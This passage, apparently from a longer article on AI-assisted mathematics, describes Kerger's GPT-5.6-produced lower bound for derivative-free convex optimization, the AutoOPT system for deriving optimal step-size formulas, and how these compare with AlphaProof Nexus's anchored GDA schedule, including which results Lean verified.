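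Jang and Ryu report no formal check. An early version of their paper also claimed partial results for the equation with a smaller constant in place of 3, but they later found an error that invalidated the argument. They had checked that part less carefully because it was not the main result.

### A lower bound with GPT-5.6

*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, preprint, July 2026) concerns methods that minimize a convex function f by computing its values but not its gradient. The domain is the unit ball in d dimensions, and f itself has Lipschitz constant 1. A method from 1996 needs order d² evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an accuracy of order 1/√d. The best earlier lower bound was only of order d. Kerger raises it to order d²/log d for all deterministic methods, so the 1996 method is close to optimal.

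The hard functions have the form

f(x, z) = max over i of (x_i/2 + ⟨w_i, z⟩),

with d/2 hidden vectors w_i of d/2 coordinates each. There are about d²/4 unknown numbers, and, roughly speaking, each evaluation reveals one. The proof imagines an opponent who answers every query while leaving as much freedom in the w_i as possible. After too few queries, two functions still fit all the answers but have minimizers far apart, and no single output is good for both. As with anchored GDA, the constants are loose. The proof sets the accuracy at 10⁻⁷/√d.

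Kerger credits the solution to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and "not the author of this paper". Kerger chose the problem and wrote a long prompt that defined it precisely and listed results that would not count, such as randomized algorithms or rounded answers. The prompt served much the same purpose as the fixed part of a Lean file in AlphaProof Nexus, but was written in ordinary language. The model returned a first proof after 148 minutes, for accuracy of order 1/d³. In a second session of 230 minutes, it extended the result to 1/√d.

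The Lean proof covers only the first version. The second is stronger, because it shows that even a much less accurate answer requires nearly d² evaluations. Kerger checked the second version by hand, since Lean's libraries lack much of the convex geometry it uses.

### AutoOPT

AutoOPT, the system that Kim and colleagues described in August 2026, automates the step from numerical results to formulas. It writes and runs its own code for the numerical stage, which is performance estimation. People choose the problem and approve or edit the work at each stage. The experiments ran mostly on a laptop, with a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription.

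One result is a method for making the gradient small when minimizing a smooth convex function. AutoOPT calculated step sizes for N from 1 to 25, and GPT found formulas that fit them. The guarantee is

‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ 47.3·K²‖x_0 − x*‖²/(N + 1)⁴.

The number 47.3 is the fourth power of the lemniscate constant, the ratio of perimeter to diameter of a figure-eight curve. The best earlier guarantee used 64 instead.

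For N = 1, the method is a single gradient step of length √2/K, the same as the first step of the silver schedule. To see why, let K = R = 1. After a step of length h, the gradient on x²/2 has size |1 − h|. On a function with constant slope 1/(1 + h) away from its minimum, the gradient still has size 1/(1 + h). For h > 1, a longer step increases the first gradient and decreases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at h = √2.

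AutoOPT's other result is a formula for a method used on strongly convex functions, whose curvature stays above some positive constant. Adrien Taylor and Yoel Drori had previously calculated the method's step sizes only for N up to 5.

Lean checked the convergence guarantees of both methods, and the researchers confirmed that the formal statements matched those in the paper. For the gradient-norm method, branch-and-bound rather than Lean established that the step sizes are the best possible for N up to 5. For N from 6 to 25, the solver showed only that small changes to the step sizes would not help.

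### What AlphaProof Nexus did differently

AlphaProof Nexus searched for a schedule and a proof for all t together, without first calculating numbers for particular horizons. The formulas in its anchored GDA schedule do not depend on a fixed horizon, so a user can stop at any time. The coefficients of AutoOPT's gradient-norm method, by contrast, depend on the number of steps N, which a user has to choose in advance. Performance estimation is used to find the smallest possible bound, whereas AlphaProof Nexus stopped at the first complete proof, however loose its constant.

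Performance estimation might have led researchers to the same schedule. The proof by Surina and colleagues compares each point only with the next point and with the saddle point, using monotonicity and the Lipschitz property. A semidefinite program can include all of these inequalities, so for any fixed number of steps, its bound would have been at least as good as the theorem's. Anyone who had guessed the schedule in 2019 could have tested it this way for a few dozen steps.

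Finding the schedule from such calculations would have been harder. With N = 1, the anchor has no effect, and a gradient step of size α_0 multiplies the squared gradient norm on Kxy by 1 + K²α_0², so the best step size is zero. One could assume that the step size falls like 1/t^p and compare values of p, but the wrong value can look best in short runs, as happens with the exponent 0.45 on xy.

Short runs could not have ruled out a logarithmic factor either. In the earlier run on xy, t times the squared gradient norm is still rising after the first few dozen steps, which could look like the start of logarithmic growth.

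Neither Surina and colleagues nor Cai and Zheng mention performance estimation or any study that applied it to anchored GDA. Several people had the relevant expertise, including Ryu, who later helped develop the branch-and-bound method, and Taylor, who co-wrote a 2022 paper on the last iterate of the optimistic method.
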